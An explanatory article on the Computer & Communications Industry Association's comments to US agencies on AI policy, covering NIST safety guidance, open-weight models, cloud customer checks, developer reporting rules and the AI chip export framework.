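# The Computer &amp; Communications Industry Association's submissions to US federal AI policy processes

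## What is CCIA, and how does a trade association's comment enter federal AI policy?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a Washington-based trade association that represents technology and communications companies before governments and courts. When a US federal agency considers a new rule or policy, it often asks the public for written views, called comments, which usually go onto a public docket. CCIA files comments regularly. Since the end of 2023 it has sent comments on artificial intelligence to several agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). How much a comment can achieve depends a good deal on the notice it answers, since agencies must give commenters a reasoned reply in only some proceedings.

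### Origins, members and money

Seven technology chief executives founded CCIA in 1972, according to its own timeline. SNAC, a shared database of archival records, lists its early members as mainframe vendors, software houses, leasing and maintenance companies, makers of peripherals and data equipment, and specialised carriers. Many such firms had to work around IBM or AT&T, and CCIA's first campaigns reflected that. In 1973–74 it submitted a white paper on IBM's anticompetitive conduct. In 1982 it took a leading part in an inquiry, after which the Federal Communications Commission made telephone carriers open their networks to computer services. Its motto is still "Open Markets. Open Systems. Open Networks."

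The companies behind the motto have changed. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists seats for Amazon (the vice-chair), Apple, Google and the satellite company EchoStar. CCIA has named Meta as a member in a federal filing, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, says it is a member. CCIA also told NIST in 2024 that its members included semiconductor companies. Google and Meta develop large AI models, and Amazon and Google rent out cloud computing and design their own AI chips. CCIA began with companies that challenged dominant suppliers, but it now represents several such suppliers and uses "open markets" to support different causes. When the European Commission reviewed its Digital Markets Act, a law meant to open large platforms to rivals, CCIA complained that the review overlooked harm to consumers and innovation.

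CCIA says its members have a combined total of more than 1.6 million workers and over $100 billion in research and development spending. The association itself is far smaller, with a Washington staff, offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom, and specialised centres for litigation, economic research, state policy, and space and spectrum. Its president, Matt Schruers, is a lawyer who joined from private practice in 2005, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

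Public records give only a partial picture of CCIA's funding and lobbying spending. Trade associations like CCIA get most of their money from members' dues. Their annual returns to the Internal Revenue Service show revenue, spending and executives' pay, but since 2020 the Treasury has not required them to name their contributors on the return. They also report their lobbying expenses every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. However, the Act's definition of a lobbying contact excludes written comments in a public proceeding and replies to a Federal Register notice that asks for views. CCIA's lobbying total is therefore a poor guide to the effort behind its comments, and it leaves out whatever Amazon, Google or Meta spend on their own lobbyists.

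### The 2023 white paper

CCIA set out its general position before it sent any of the federal filings discussed here. On 27 June 2023, while Congress was considering AI legislation, it released *Understanding AI* (CCIA, 2023), a white paper intended to guide policymakers. *Understanding AI* describes AI as a family of related technologies: automated decision-making, machine perception, language processing and machine learning. A rule written for chatbots could also cover translation tools or software that finds potholes. CCIA concluded that regulators should consider outcomes in context and not regulate the mechanism that produces them.

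CCIA argued that it should generally make little or no difference to the law whether a person or a machine performs an act. A lender who discriminates breaks the same statute with or without an algorithm. CCIA therefore wanted agencies to apply existing discrimination, product liability and intellectual property law to AI, and legislators to add new rules only where existing ones fail. Equal treatment would also remove any legal advantage in moving a decision from people to machines, or back.

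This argument is persuasive in the lender's case, but less so on proof. A rejected applicant has to show that discrimination occurred, and the evidence may be inside a model that neither the applicant nor the lender can interpret. CCIA partly addressed this problem by saying that people should have relevant information about a system's design, training and operation. In the same passage, it asked for protection of confidential business information, but it offered no test for cases where the two conflict.

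CCIA wanted any necessary new rules to scale with risk, and it pointed to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for identifying and managing AI risks. Medical diagnosis would require human supervision and significant disclosure. A system that moves pallets around a warehouse would need much less transparency than one that makes lending decisions. CCIA classed content moderation as low-risk, alongside video games, with little or perhaps no need for human review. Some of its members moderate content on an enormous scale, and a person who lost their livelihood to an automated account suspension might consider the risk higher.

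The paper also contains seven principles for responsible development:

- design for social benefit
- design to avoid unfair outcomes
- analyse and minimise risks during design
- consider risks to third parties, and also the benefits
- use up-to-date safety, security and privacy practices
- monitor and govern identified risks in deployed systems
- provide appropriate disclosures

These are general enough that few developers would reject them, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that a company had broken one.

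The paper is more definite about liability. CCIA proposed that whoever trains a model may be liable for defects inherent in its design. The operator would generally be liable for how the system is deployed, but not for design flaws or for what users do with it. A user who requests defamatory text, for example, would be responsible for it. Companies that supply computing power would generally not be liable, on the ground that they act as intermediaries or common carriers. CCIA's example of a culpable developer is one who intentionally builds a model that ranks people of colour as less creditworthy. The paper does not work through harder cases, such as a developer who produces the same ranking by accident or a chatbot that defames someone unprompted, though the developer may be liable if these count as inherent defects. The exemption for computing power would directly benefit CCIA members that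 sell it.

CCIA opposed creating a new AI agency, arguing that it would duplicate the work of existing ones. It preferred that existing agencies keep responsibility for their own areas, with NIST or a similar office coordinating. The housing department, for example, would still handle housing discrimination.

Joshua Landau, CCIA's senior counsel for innovation policy, copied the paper's seven principles into CCIA's February 2024 comment to NIST. He cited the paper again in October 2025, in CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, to support a warning to OSTP against "blanket strategies" for AI.

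### What an agency must do with a comment

In a request for information (RFI), an agency asks for views without proposing a rule. No general statute requires the agency to answer the replies, explain what it thought of them, or take any further step. RFIs appeal to commenters because the agency may not yet have a draft, so an argument can still shape what goes into one. OSTP's notice of 26 September 2025, which Landau was answering, was an RFI.

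When an agency proposes a rule, section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish the rule's terms or substance, give interested persons a chance to submit written views, consider those views, and issue the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments, and judges can set aside a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The agency doesn't have to agree with any commenter, and it doesn't decide by the number of comments on each side. But a detailed objection on the docket can support a later lawsuit, which matters to CCIA because it has its own litigation centre. In spring 2024, CCIA commented on a proposed rulemaking of this type about cyber and security threats.

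An interim final rule takes effect immediately, and the agency takes comments afterwards. The agency normally needs a legal ground to skip the earlier comment round, such as good cause to find that prior notice would be impracticable or against the public interest. It may revise the rule in response to comments or leave the interim version in force for years.

### Why export rules are different

Export controls are largely outside this system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department body that runs them, acts mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1762 of that Act (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts functions under the export-control part of the statute from section 553 of title 5 and from sections 701 to 706, which provide for judicial review. BIS can therefore issue a binding control without first seeking public comment. If it does invite comments and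 then ignores them, a company cannot challenge the rule in court on the ordinary procedural ground, though it may still be able to bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS exceeded its powers.

Congress had treated export controls similarly in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the Administrative Procedure Act itself exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment. There is also a practical reason, because a long public consultation on a chip control would give its targets months to stock up.

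Despite the exemption, the 2018 Act requires a notice and comment period as part of identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" for control. In October 2020, CCIA (2020) responded to a Commerce Department inquiry about foundational technologies, asking for narrow controls that would keep US exporters competitive with foreign firms.

BIS's latest AI rule shows how little chance commenters have to change an interim final rule before it takes effect. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90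 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. Their deadline therefore falls about four weeks after the comment period closes, even if BIS has not responded to any comments. The law firm suggests that companies consider raising concerns directly or through trade associations. The docket may not be the best place to do so, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

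### The submissions

Most of CCIA's AI filings answer requests for views, and they go to agencies with different powers. Landau signed the comments to NIST in 2024 and to OSTP in 2025. The OSTP comments refer to two others from July 2024, one on competition and one on patents. In December 2025, CCIA (2025) announced a filing with the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export-promotion body. Tricia McCleary, the information policy manager, spoke for the association when CCIA (2026) commented on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. On 28 October 2026, CCIA published comments for the US Trade Representative's annual report on foreign trade barriers, a general trade proceeding rather than an AI one.

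The table is selective and includes one press statement. CCIA has also opposed limits on chip exports in letters and public statements. Such letters and statements do not respond to an agency notice or require an agency to do anything.

| Date | Recipient | Type of notice | CCIA author | Main request or subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | NIST | RFI | Joshua Landau, for CCIA | Guidance for deployers and users as well as developers, starting from existing standards |
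| July 2024 | Justice Department | Request for comments | CCIA | Competition in AI |
| July 2024 | Patent and Trademark Office | Request for comments | CCIA | Effect of AI on prior art and patentability |
| March 2025 | OSTP | RFI | CCIA | Priorities for the AI Action Plan |
| October 2025 | OSTP | RFI | Joshua Landau, for CCIA | Displace state AI laws at least in part; keep fair use |
| December 2025 | International Trade Administration | RFI | CCIA | A flexible, proactive strategy for exporting US AI |
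| March 2026 | NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | RFI | CCIA; Tricia McCleary as spokesperson | Flexible, risk-based treatment of AI agents |
| 20 March 2026 | White House | None (press statement) | Matt Schruers, in Broadband Breakfast | Response to the White House legislative framework; warning against overly restrictive rules |
| October 2026 | US Trade Representative | Annual request for comments | CCIA | Foreign trade barriers |

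### Do comments change rules?

The best-known political science study of business influence through comments found that businesses often get what they want. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined about 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. The Yackees coded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation, then compared the proposed rules with the final ones. Agencies appeared to change rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but the Yackees found no comparable shift towards other kinds of commenter.

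Marissa Martino Golden had reached a milder conclusion in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), which examined comments on 11 rules at three agencies. Businesses participated heavily, but Golden found that they had no undue influence and that the agencies seldom changed the core of a proposal. The two results are partly compatible, because an agency can keep the core of a rule and still concede on thresholds, deadlines and exemptions, which may be what a company cares about most.

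Later studies examined lobbying outside the comment period. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 of the Environmental Protection Agency's air-pollution standards. They found that, before a proposal appeared, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups had. In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House budget office. Lobbying during that review was associated with changes to the rules, and changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied. They did not find the same for public interest groups. If much of the influence happens in meetings, a written comment may record arguments the agency has already heard.

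These findings describe patterns across many rules, and they transfer poorly to a single association. The Yackees could compare a proposal with a final text, but most of CCIA's AI filings respond to RFIs, which have no proposal to compare. Other commenters also often ask for the same thing, and the agency may have wanted it all along. In October 2025, for example, Landau's comment asked the administration to stand behind fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Landau quoted President Trump and the White House AI adviser David Sacks, who had both taken that side months earlier, so the idea cannot have come from the comment. The same caution applies to CCIA's timeline, in which the association credits its own advocacy for the removal of software from export restrictions in 1996.

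Better evidence would be an agency's written reply to the comment, or an unusual request that later appears in the agency's text. In February 2024, Landau suggested that NIST consider a centre for disclosing AI vulnerabilities, which is specific enough to trace in this way. The advice to build on existing standards cannot be traced this way, because agencies were supposed to prefer voluntary consensus standards under federal policy long before CCIA wrote.

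## What did CCIA ask for when agencies carried out Biden's AI order?

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on AI safety testing and synthetic content and to report on the risks and benefits of models that anyone can download. The department also had to make developers of the most powerful models report on their work, and to propose rules requiring cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models.

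CCIA commented on all four pieces of work in 2024. It opposed only the cloud proposal outright. It wanted looser terms for the developers' reports. It mostly offered advice on the safety guidance and on downloadable models, where agencies had not proposed binding rules.

### NIST's safety guidance

In its February 2024 comment, CCIA argued that an AI system's safety depends on how companies deploy it and how people use it, as well as on how the developer built it. It therefore asked NIST to write guidance for deployers and users too. For instance, a hospital that connects a general chatbot to patient records may create risks the developer never tested for. The request benefits an association of developers by spreading responsibility to their customers, but the reasoning is sound. CCIA also suggested that NIST consider whether cloud providers need their own guidance, although several CCIA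 members are cloud providers.

CCIA wanted NIST to start from existing standards and named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can be certified under this standard by showing that it has suitable procedures, but certification doesn't establish that any particular model is safe.

Much of the comment concerned red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. CCIA pointed out that AI developers use the word for several activities: exploiting security holes, using hostile prompts to get unwanted answers, and exploring the limits of what a system can do. Each has its own goals and measures, so CCIA asked NIST to define the term more precisely. It opposed checklists, arguing that attackers explore freely instead of following one. It also said that red-teaming should take place both before and after release, and that companies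 that build on a model should test their own applications. Without specific requirements, however, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company had tested enough.

NIST had also asked whether small organisations could afford red-teaming. CCIA answered that they could, and that nobody should build an AI system they cannot red-team themselves or through an outside consultant.

This is the strictest principle in any of the four filings, and it is hard to reconcile with what CCIA admitted elsewhere in the same comment. CCIA said its members lacked knowledge in some areas, such as evaluating whether a model would withhold knowledge about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that good benchmarks for generative AI did not yet exist. It also said that testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material may itself produce illegal images, and that legal uncertainty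 had sometimes delayed members' efforts. Taken literally, the principle would have stopped some members from building models they were already selling. Consultants could help with weapons knowledge, but they face the same criminal law on abuse images. CCIA asked NIST for guidance on how to do such testing legally, though NIST cannot grant immunity from prosecution.

CCIA also told NIST that watermarking (placing a detectable signal in AI-generated media) and detection were limited and might never be a true solution. It suggested that musicians could certify their genuine recordings, which is much easier than attaching an irremovable label to every fake. CCIA also compared a comic video of George W. Bush singing with an advertisement that fabricates an opponent's statements. Software may be unable to tell satire from deception, so CCIA thought that punishing people who deceive might work far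 better than technical measures. That would also shift responsibility from the company whose model made the video to the user who published it, and it would do little about users who are anonymous or abroad.

NIST published its main response, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. This voluntary companion to the AI Risk Management Framework covers 12 risks, including weapons information and abusive imagery, and suggests just over 200 actions. The actions include regular adversarial testing, and many apply to organisations that deploy or operate AI as well as to developers. In a separate November report on synthetic content, NIST treated watermarking as one of several imperfect techniques.

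All this is close to what CCIA wanted, but it is weak evidence of influence, since Biden's order had already called for a generative AI companion to the framework and for red-teaming guidelines. The proposed disclosure centre is a better test of influence. CCIA wanted it to share one company's red-teaming findings with others, and compared it to "NIST's existing Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program". (The non-profit MITRE runs that programme with funding from the Department of Homeland Security; NIST maintains a related database.) In the profile, NIST noted that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents and encouraged organisations to record and share them, but it did not set up the centre.

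### NTIA and open-weight models

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on communications policy, handled the question of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. If a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model privately, adapt it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Publication gives small companies and researchers access to technology they could not afford to build, but it also gives access to people who want to misuse it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) cites research in which removing the safety features from a version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200.

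NTIA opened its inquiry on 26 February 2024 and gave commenters 30 days. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), CCIA and three other groups asked for at least 60 more days, citing the breadth of the questions. NTIA does not seem to have agreed, since CCIA announced its comment on 27 March and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) was still complaining about the short comment period when it filed. NTIA had little time to spare because Biden's order required a report within 270 days, by late July.

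When it announced the filing, CCIA (2024) asked regulators to weigh the risks and benefits of "public innovation", its term for open development, but not to put "a thumb on the scale" for either open or closed models. Neutrality suits an association whose members include Meta, which had built its AI strategy around open weights, and Google, which offered both open and closed models. The comment itself was more favourable to openness. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, CCIA emphasised that open models could bring better security, less bias and lower costs.

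CCIA's main legal concern was the term "dual-use foundation model". NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the notice that opened the inquiry, repeats the definition in Biden's order. It covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, work across many contexts, and perform well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. CCIA warned that without a clear distinction between dual-use and other models, open development would become practically impossible in the United States for all but the best-funded developers.

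The likely reasoning is that a small developer who cannot tell whether a model counts as dual-use must either pay for testing and legal advice or keep the weights private, whereas a large company can absorb the cost. The definition gives grounds for this worry, because almost any open model can be modified and whether the result would be dangerous is a matter of judgement. But CCIA was looking ahead when it referred to "the ultimate rule", since NTIA was preparing a report to the President and had not proposed a rule.

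A clear size threshold also has drawbacks, as NTIA showed in its report that July. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion parameters, was too small to meet the definition, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Some biological design tools and many image generators also fell below the threshold. NTIA concluded that numerical measures could help pick out models for closer scrutiny but would gradually become outdated. It listed ten factors for the government to consider, including training data, versatility and tested capabilities. Weighing those factors may well be a better way to find dangerous models, but it gives small developers less of the certainty that CCIA wanted.

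NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set risk thresholds, and act if the risks grew. This was much closer to CCIA's position than to the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), which called for keeping the weights of high-risk models from wide release. NTIA was not strictly neutral, however, since it suggested subsidies for open models and, where appropriate, compulsory audits of certain closed models, whose abilities give an early indication of what open models will later be able to do.

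CCIA was one of 332 commenters, and many others had also argued against restrictions. In its notes, NTIA quoted CCIA as one of eight commenters who described openness as a spectrum or gradient. It quoted only CCIA for the point that open models are easier to understand and test. NTIA's analysis centred on marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. In its long note on commenters who recommended this approach, NTIA quoted Meta, Microsoft and the Chamber of Commerce, but not CCIA.

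### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure, such as servers, storage and networks. They and their foreign resellers would need a programme for identifying their foreign customers. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The identification requirement came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement came from Biden's AI order.

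CCIA objected to the proposal on 29 April, first challenging the department's legal authority. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President regulate transactions that involve foreign property or interests. CCIA argued that a provider can identify its foreign customers only by checking every customer, so the rule would in practice regulate dealings between Americans. A court might decide that checking who is foreign is a necessary step in regulating foreign transactions.

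CCIA's second legal argument had a better record in court. Congress has barred the President from using the Act to regulate the flow of information or informational materials, whatever their format. The proposed rule covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, all of which help carry information across borders. In 2020, federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exception. The exception would be harder to apply to a company that rents thousands of chips to train a model, and Commerce could have resolved much of the objection by dropping the network services from the rule.

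On privacy, CCIA argued that providers would have to collect and keep personal data that they were required to minimise under other laws, including the European Union's data protection regulation and many of the 16 state privacy laws then enacted. It said the rule would create more data for hostile governments to steal, while the Justice Department was trying to keep large sets of Americans' data away from them. It also said foreign governments might demand the records or copy the requirement, which could expose dissidents and journalists.

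CCIA then argued that the checks would not stop attackers, who could use stolen identities or hijacked accounts. The Volt Typhoon hackers, whom the FBI has linked to China, hid the source of their attacks by sending traffic through other people's routers and cameras. CCIA relied heavily on a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which warned that identity checks could enlarge the market for stolen credentials. The committee has relevant expertise, but its members are industry executives, so it is not an independent source on the cost of regulating industry. CCIA added that compliance costs would force providers to withdraw many free security services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. Cloudflare, a CCIA member, offers such a service.

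The evasion argument is persuasive when applied to a hacker who needs one server for an afternoon, but much weaker when applied to the AI reports. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars, so a customer would struggle to do it unnoticed under a stolen name. CCIA said little about this part of the rule in its own filing, beyond saying that the AI reports would damage trust in American providers.

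CCIA wanted the Commerce Department to rely mainly on abuse-deterrence programmes instead, in which providers watch for suspicious behaviour and respond to it. The proposal already allowed providers with such a programme to seek an exemption from the identity checks, though not from the AI reports. But CCIA found serious gaps in the exemption process. The department had set no deadline for a decision, had given little guidance on how to apply, and could revoke an exemption at any time without notice or appeal. CCIA predicted that many companies would therefore pay for the identity checks, which it considered ineffective, rather than risk investing in something better. The department could have fixed these gaps without abandoning the rule.

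CCIA (2024) gave the AI reports more attention in a joint letter of the same day, signed with ten other associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and groups representing German and Japanese industry. They asked Commerce to split the rule in two and consider the AI part separately. They also asked it to limit AI reporting to countries of concern and to explain how reporting would fit with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of customer records without legal process.

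The letter's main technical objection was that cloud providers could not report on customers' AI training or cybersecurity practices because they do not readily have access to that information. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it does not normally inspect the customer's code or data, and many customers choose a provider partly for that reason. The objection is therefore strong against requiring providers to describe how a customer trains a model, but less convincing against requiring them to report that a foreign customer has used enough computing power to train a very large one.

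### Reports from AI developers

In September 2024 BIS, the export-control bureau, proposed requiring developers to report on their largest models and computing clusters. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industry for national defence. A company would have to report if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or acquired a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had very fast connections between its machines. It would also have to report plans to do either within six months.

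The cluster threshold covers machines that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the model threshold at its theoretical maximum speed, and about 29 days at 40% of that speed.

CCIA accepted the principle of reporting and did not ask BIS to raise the thresholds. Its 11 October comment focused on how the system would work.

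| Subject | BIS proposal | CCIA's request |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Every quarter | Every six months or every year |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Within 30 days | Within 60 days |
| Activity already reported and unchanged | Unclear | A short confirmation instead of a new detailed report |
| Method of submission | Email | A more secure method, with published security protocols |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Confidential treatment under the Defense Production Act | An explicit statement that reports are exempt |
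| Questionnaire | Standard survey from BIS | Open consultation on the survey and on later changes |

CCIA objected that quarterly reports would burden both the companies and the officials who had to read them. BIS had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for 15 companies, or about 333 hours each (83 a quarter). Citing industry experience, CCIA said this "vastly underestimates" the work. It gave no figure of its own, although some members may have had actual hours to report from a pilot survey BIS ran earlier in 2024. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees for the work. NTIA's report put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million, so the expense would have been small for companies working at that scale.

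The semi-annual schedule that CCIA offered could have saved work with a modest loss of warning time, but its annual schedule would have undermined the purpose of asking about plans. Suppose a company reported every January on its plans for the next six months, and decided in March to start training a model in August. BIS might not hear about it until the following January, perhaps after the company had released the model. With reports every six months, BIS would hear in July.

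CCIA's argument about security was stronger. The reports would have described some of the most valuable technology in the country, and email is a poor way to send them. CCIA's request for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act was harder to grant as worded, because only Congress can create one. But BIS could have said that it considered the reports covered by existing exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information.

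CCIA also asked for a consistent way to count computation and a list of activities that did not count as "training", a term it found unclear. A developer may train a model in several stages, so the total depends on which stages are included. CCIA recommended basing the counting method on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta. These companies had relevant expertise but were also among those most likely to have to report.

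### After the revocation

Commerce had not finalised either rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump told officials to review actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with his new AI policy. The quarterly reports never began. NIST's guidance and NTIA's report were not binding, so they did not depend on the order staying in force.

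Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the cloud proposal's AI reports, but Trump's own 2021 order still supported its identity checks. This separated the two parts that the associations had asked Commerce to split. The revocation resulted from a change of president, and there is no sign that CCIA's comments caused it or stopped Commerce from finishing either rule sooner.

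## What has CCIA said about export controls on AI chips and models?

CCIA accepts that the United States should keep advanced chips away from adversaries, but it wants few limits on selling them to anyone else. It made this argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last week of the Biden administration. In December 2025 it said it wanted the Trump administration to help sell American AI in as many countries as possible.

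### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries since 2022. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the licence requirement for these chips to all countries, with exceptions for low-risk buyers. BIS was concerned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and that a hostile actor with a large enough cluster could train a model useful for weapons or cyberattacks.

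BIS counted chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), a score for computing power. The approximate chip numbers below are based on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip that scores about 15,800.

| Destination | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | No licence needed if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules |
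| Most other countries, including India, Poland and Singapore | No licence for up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (1,700 H100s); above that, licences up to a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025–27 (50,000 H100s) |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Applications normally refused, as before |

BIS could double the cap for a country whose government gave security assurances. Large data-centre operators could also apply to become "validated end users", which meant accepting security conditions and passing a government review. A company based in the United States or a partner country could get one authorisation to build almost anywhere, but it could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and partner countries, including no more than 7% in any one country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing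 power in the United States. A US cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in capped countries and up to 70,000 in any one of them.

Other operators could apply country by country. Their limit in each country rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS calculated that these limits would keep the operators roughly a year behind the largest training clusters.

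The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure BIS had used in its proposed reporting rule. BIS would normally refuse to license the export of these weights outside the partner countries, though companies based in those countries could store them almost anywhere if they met security conditions. The rule exempted open weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. Foreign customers could still use the most advanced models over the internet.

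### The joint letter and CCIA's statement

On 20 December 2024, CCIA wrote to the White House with four other associations: TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). The letter, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (SIIA, 2024), responded to reports of a draft rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not yet published.

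When the White House announced the rule on 13 January 2025, CCIA (2025) repeated some of the objections under its own name. Jonathan McHale, its vice-president for digital trade, acknowledged that exports to adversaries raise "legitimate national security issues" but objected to restricting products that many allies use. He asked the incoming administration to review both the rule and the way BIS had made it.

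CCIA does not appear to have filed a separate comment on the rule's docket. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which co-signed the letter and whose members account for more than 99% of US chip revenue, filed a detailed comment against the rule on 15 April. That comment supports some of the letter's arguments better than the letter did.

The five associations mainly argued that caps would drive countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East towards Chinese suppliers. This was doubtful in the short term, because buyers can switch only if Chinese suppliers have chips to sell. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cites an estimate in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that only 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects. By its figures, Huawei's newer 910C delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200.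 Many smaller countries would probably not have reached a cap of 50,000 H100s by 2027 anyway.

The argument is stronger over a longer period, because a government that cannot rely on American chips has a reason to help another supplier improve. The Semiconductor Industry Association noted that Alibaba and Huawei were already expanding their cloud businesses abroad. It also pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. India would have reached it far sooner, although India has its own reasons to distrust Chinese suppliers.

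The associations also said that companies could not monitor compliance, because exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors. This objection no longer applied once the rule was published, because BIS took on the job itself. It planned to total the purchase orders in licence applications and publish the running figure for each country. For small orders, the seller had to get the buyer to certify that its purchases from all suppliers were within the annual limit.

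The Semiconductor Industry Association identified a more serious counting problem, which is that the same chip might count against a national cap each time it crosses a border as a wafer, a die or a finished part. In its hypothetical example, 0.9 million TPP of real computing power counted as 2.7 million. BIS had exempted many manufacturing shipments from the caps, so the example may exaggerate the problem, but the association considered the exemption too narrow.

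The letter made a stronger argument when it questioned whether BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system. BIS expected only 800 additional submissions, but that figure doesn't show how long officials would need to examine the security and ownership of a foreign data centre. However, a staff shortage can justify a larger budget as easily as a weaker rule. Anthropic supported the rule and also wanted more money for BIS.

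CCIA and its co-signatories were also right that BIS had not formally consulted industry. BIS did not have to seek comments in advance, and it allowed 120 days for them before companies had to comply. However, the comment period ended on 15 May 2025, the day compliance began, so BIS would have had no time to act on comments submitted near the deadline.

The associations also argued that officials had wrongly classed the rule as "not economically significant", and that the correct label would have required public participation. They had a good case on the label, because the threshold was $200 million a year and, at Anthropic's price of about $40 million for 1,700 H100s, losing 8,500 chip sales would reach it. But the label mainly determines how fully an agency must analyse costs and benefits. Correcting it would not have removed Congress's exemption for export controls.

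The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the system of validated operators would concentrate the market in a few large cloud companies, at the expense of smaller American ones. CCIA did not raise this objection. Amazon and Google, both CCIA members, were obvious candidates to become validated operators.

### Anthropic's case for the rule

In a comment filed on 29 April 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "strongly supports" the rule and urged the administration not to pause it while making changes. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, so companies with close commercial ties took opposite sides.

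Anthropic argued that Chinese buyers can get around controls aimed only at China by setting up shell companies in third countries. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials examine sales in those countries. The joint letter offered no solution to this problem. Anthropic's best example was a case in Singapore, one of the capped countries, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers that, according to Anthropic, went to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

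Its other examples were weaker. In one, smugglers sent 53,000 chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company. That is about $226 per chip, compared with more than $23,000 for an H100, so these were evidently not the chips the rule capped. South Korea was also one of the 18 partners where buyers needed no licence.

Anthropic also wanted to keep new data centres in the United States. It said chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for data centres to be built everywhere at once, and that foreign subsidies would otherwise draw construction abroad. If chips were that scarce, American manufacturers could have sold domestic buyers the chips they could not sell to capped countries, which weakens the industry's claim about lost revenue. But Anthropic had an interest too, because it needs large amounts of computing power and limits on foreign buyers would leave more for American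 developers.

It called for BIS to lower the rule's 1,700-chip allowance, since a smuggler could split a large purchase into several small ones. It also suggested letting countries with strong security earn better treatment through agreements with the United States. CCIA could have supported the second suggestion, which would have opened more markets.

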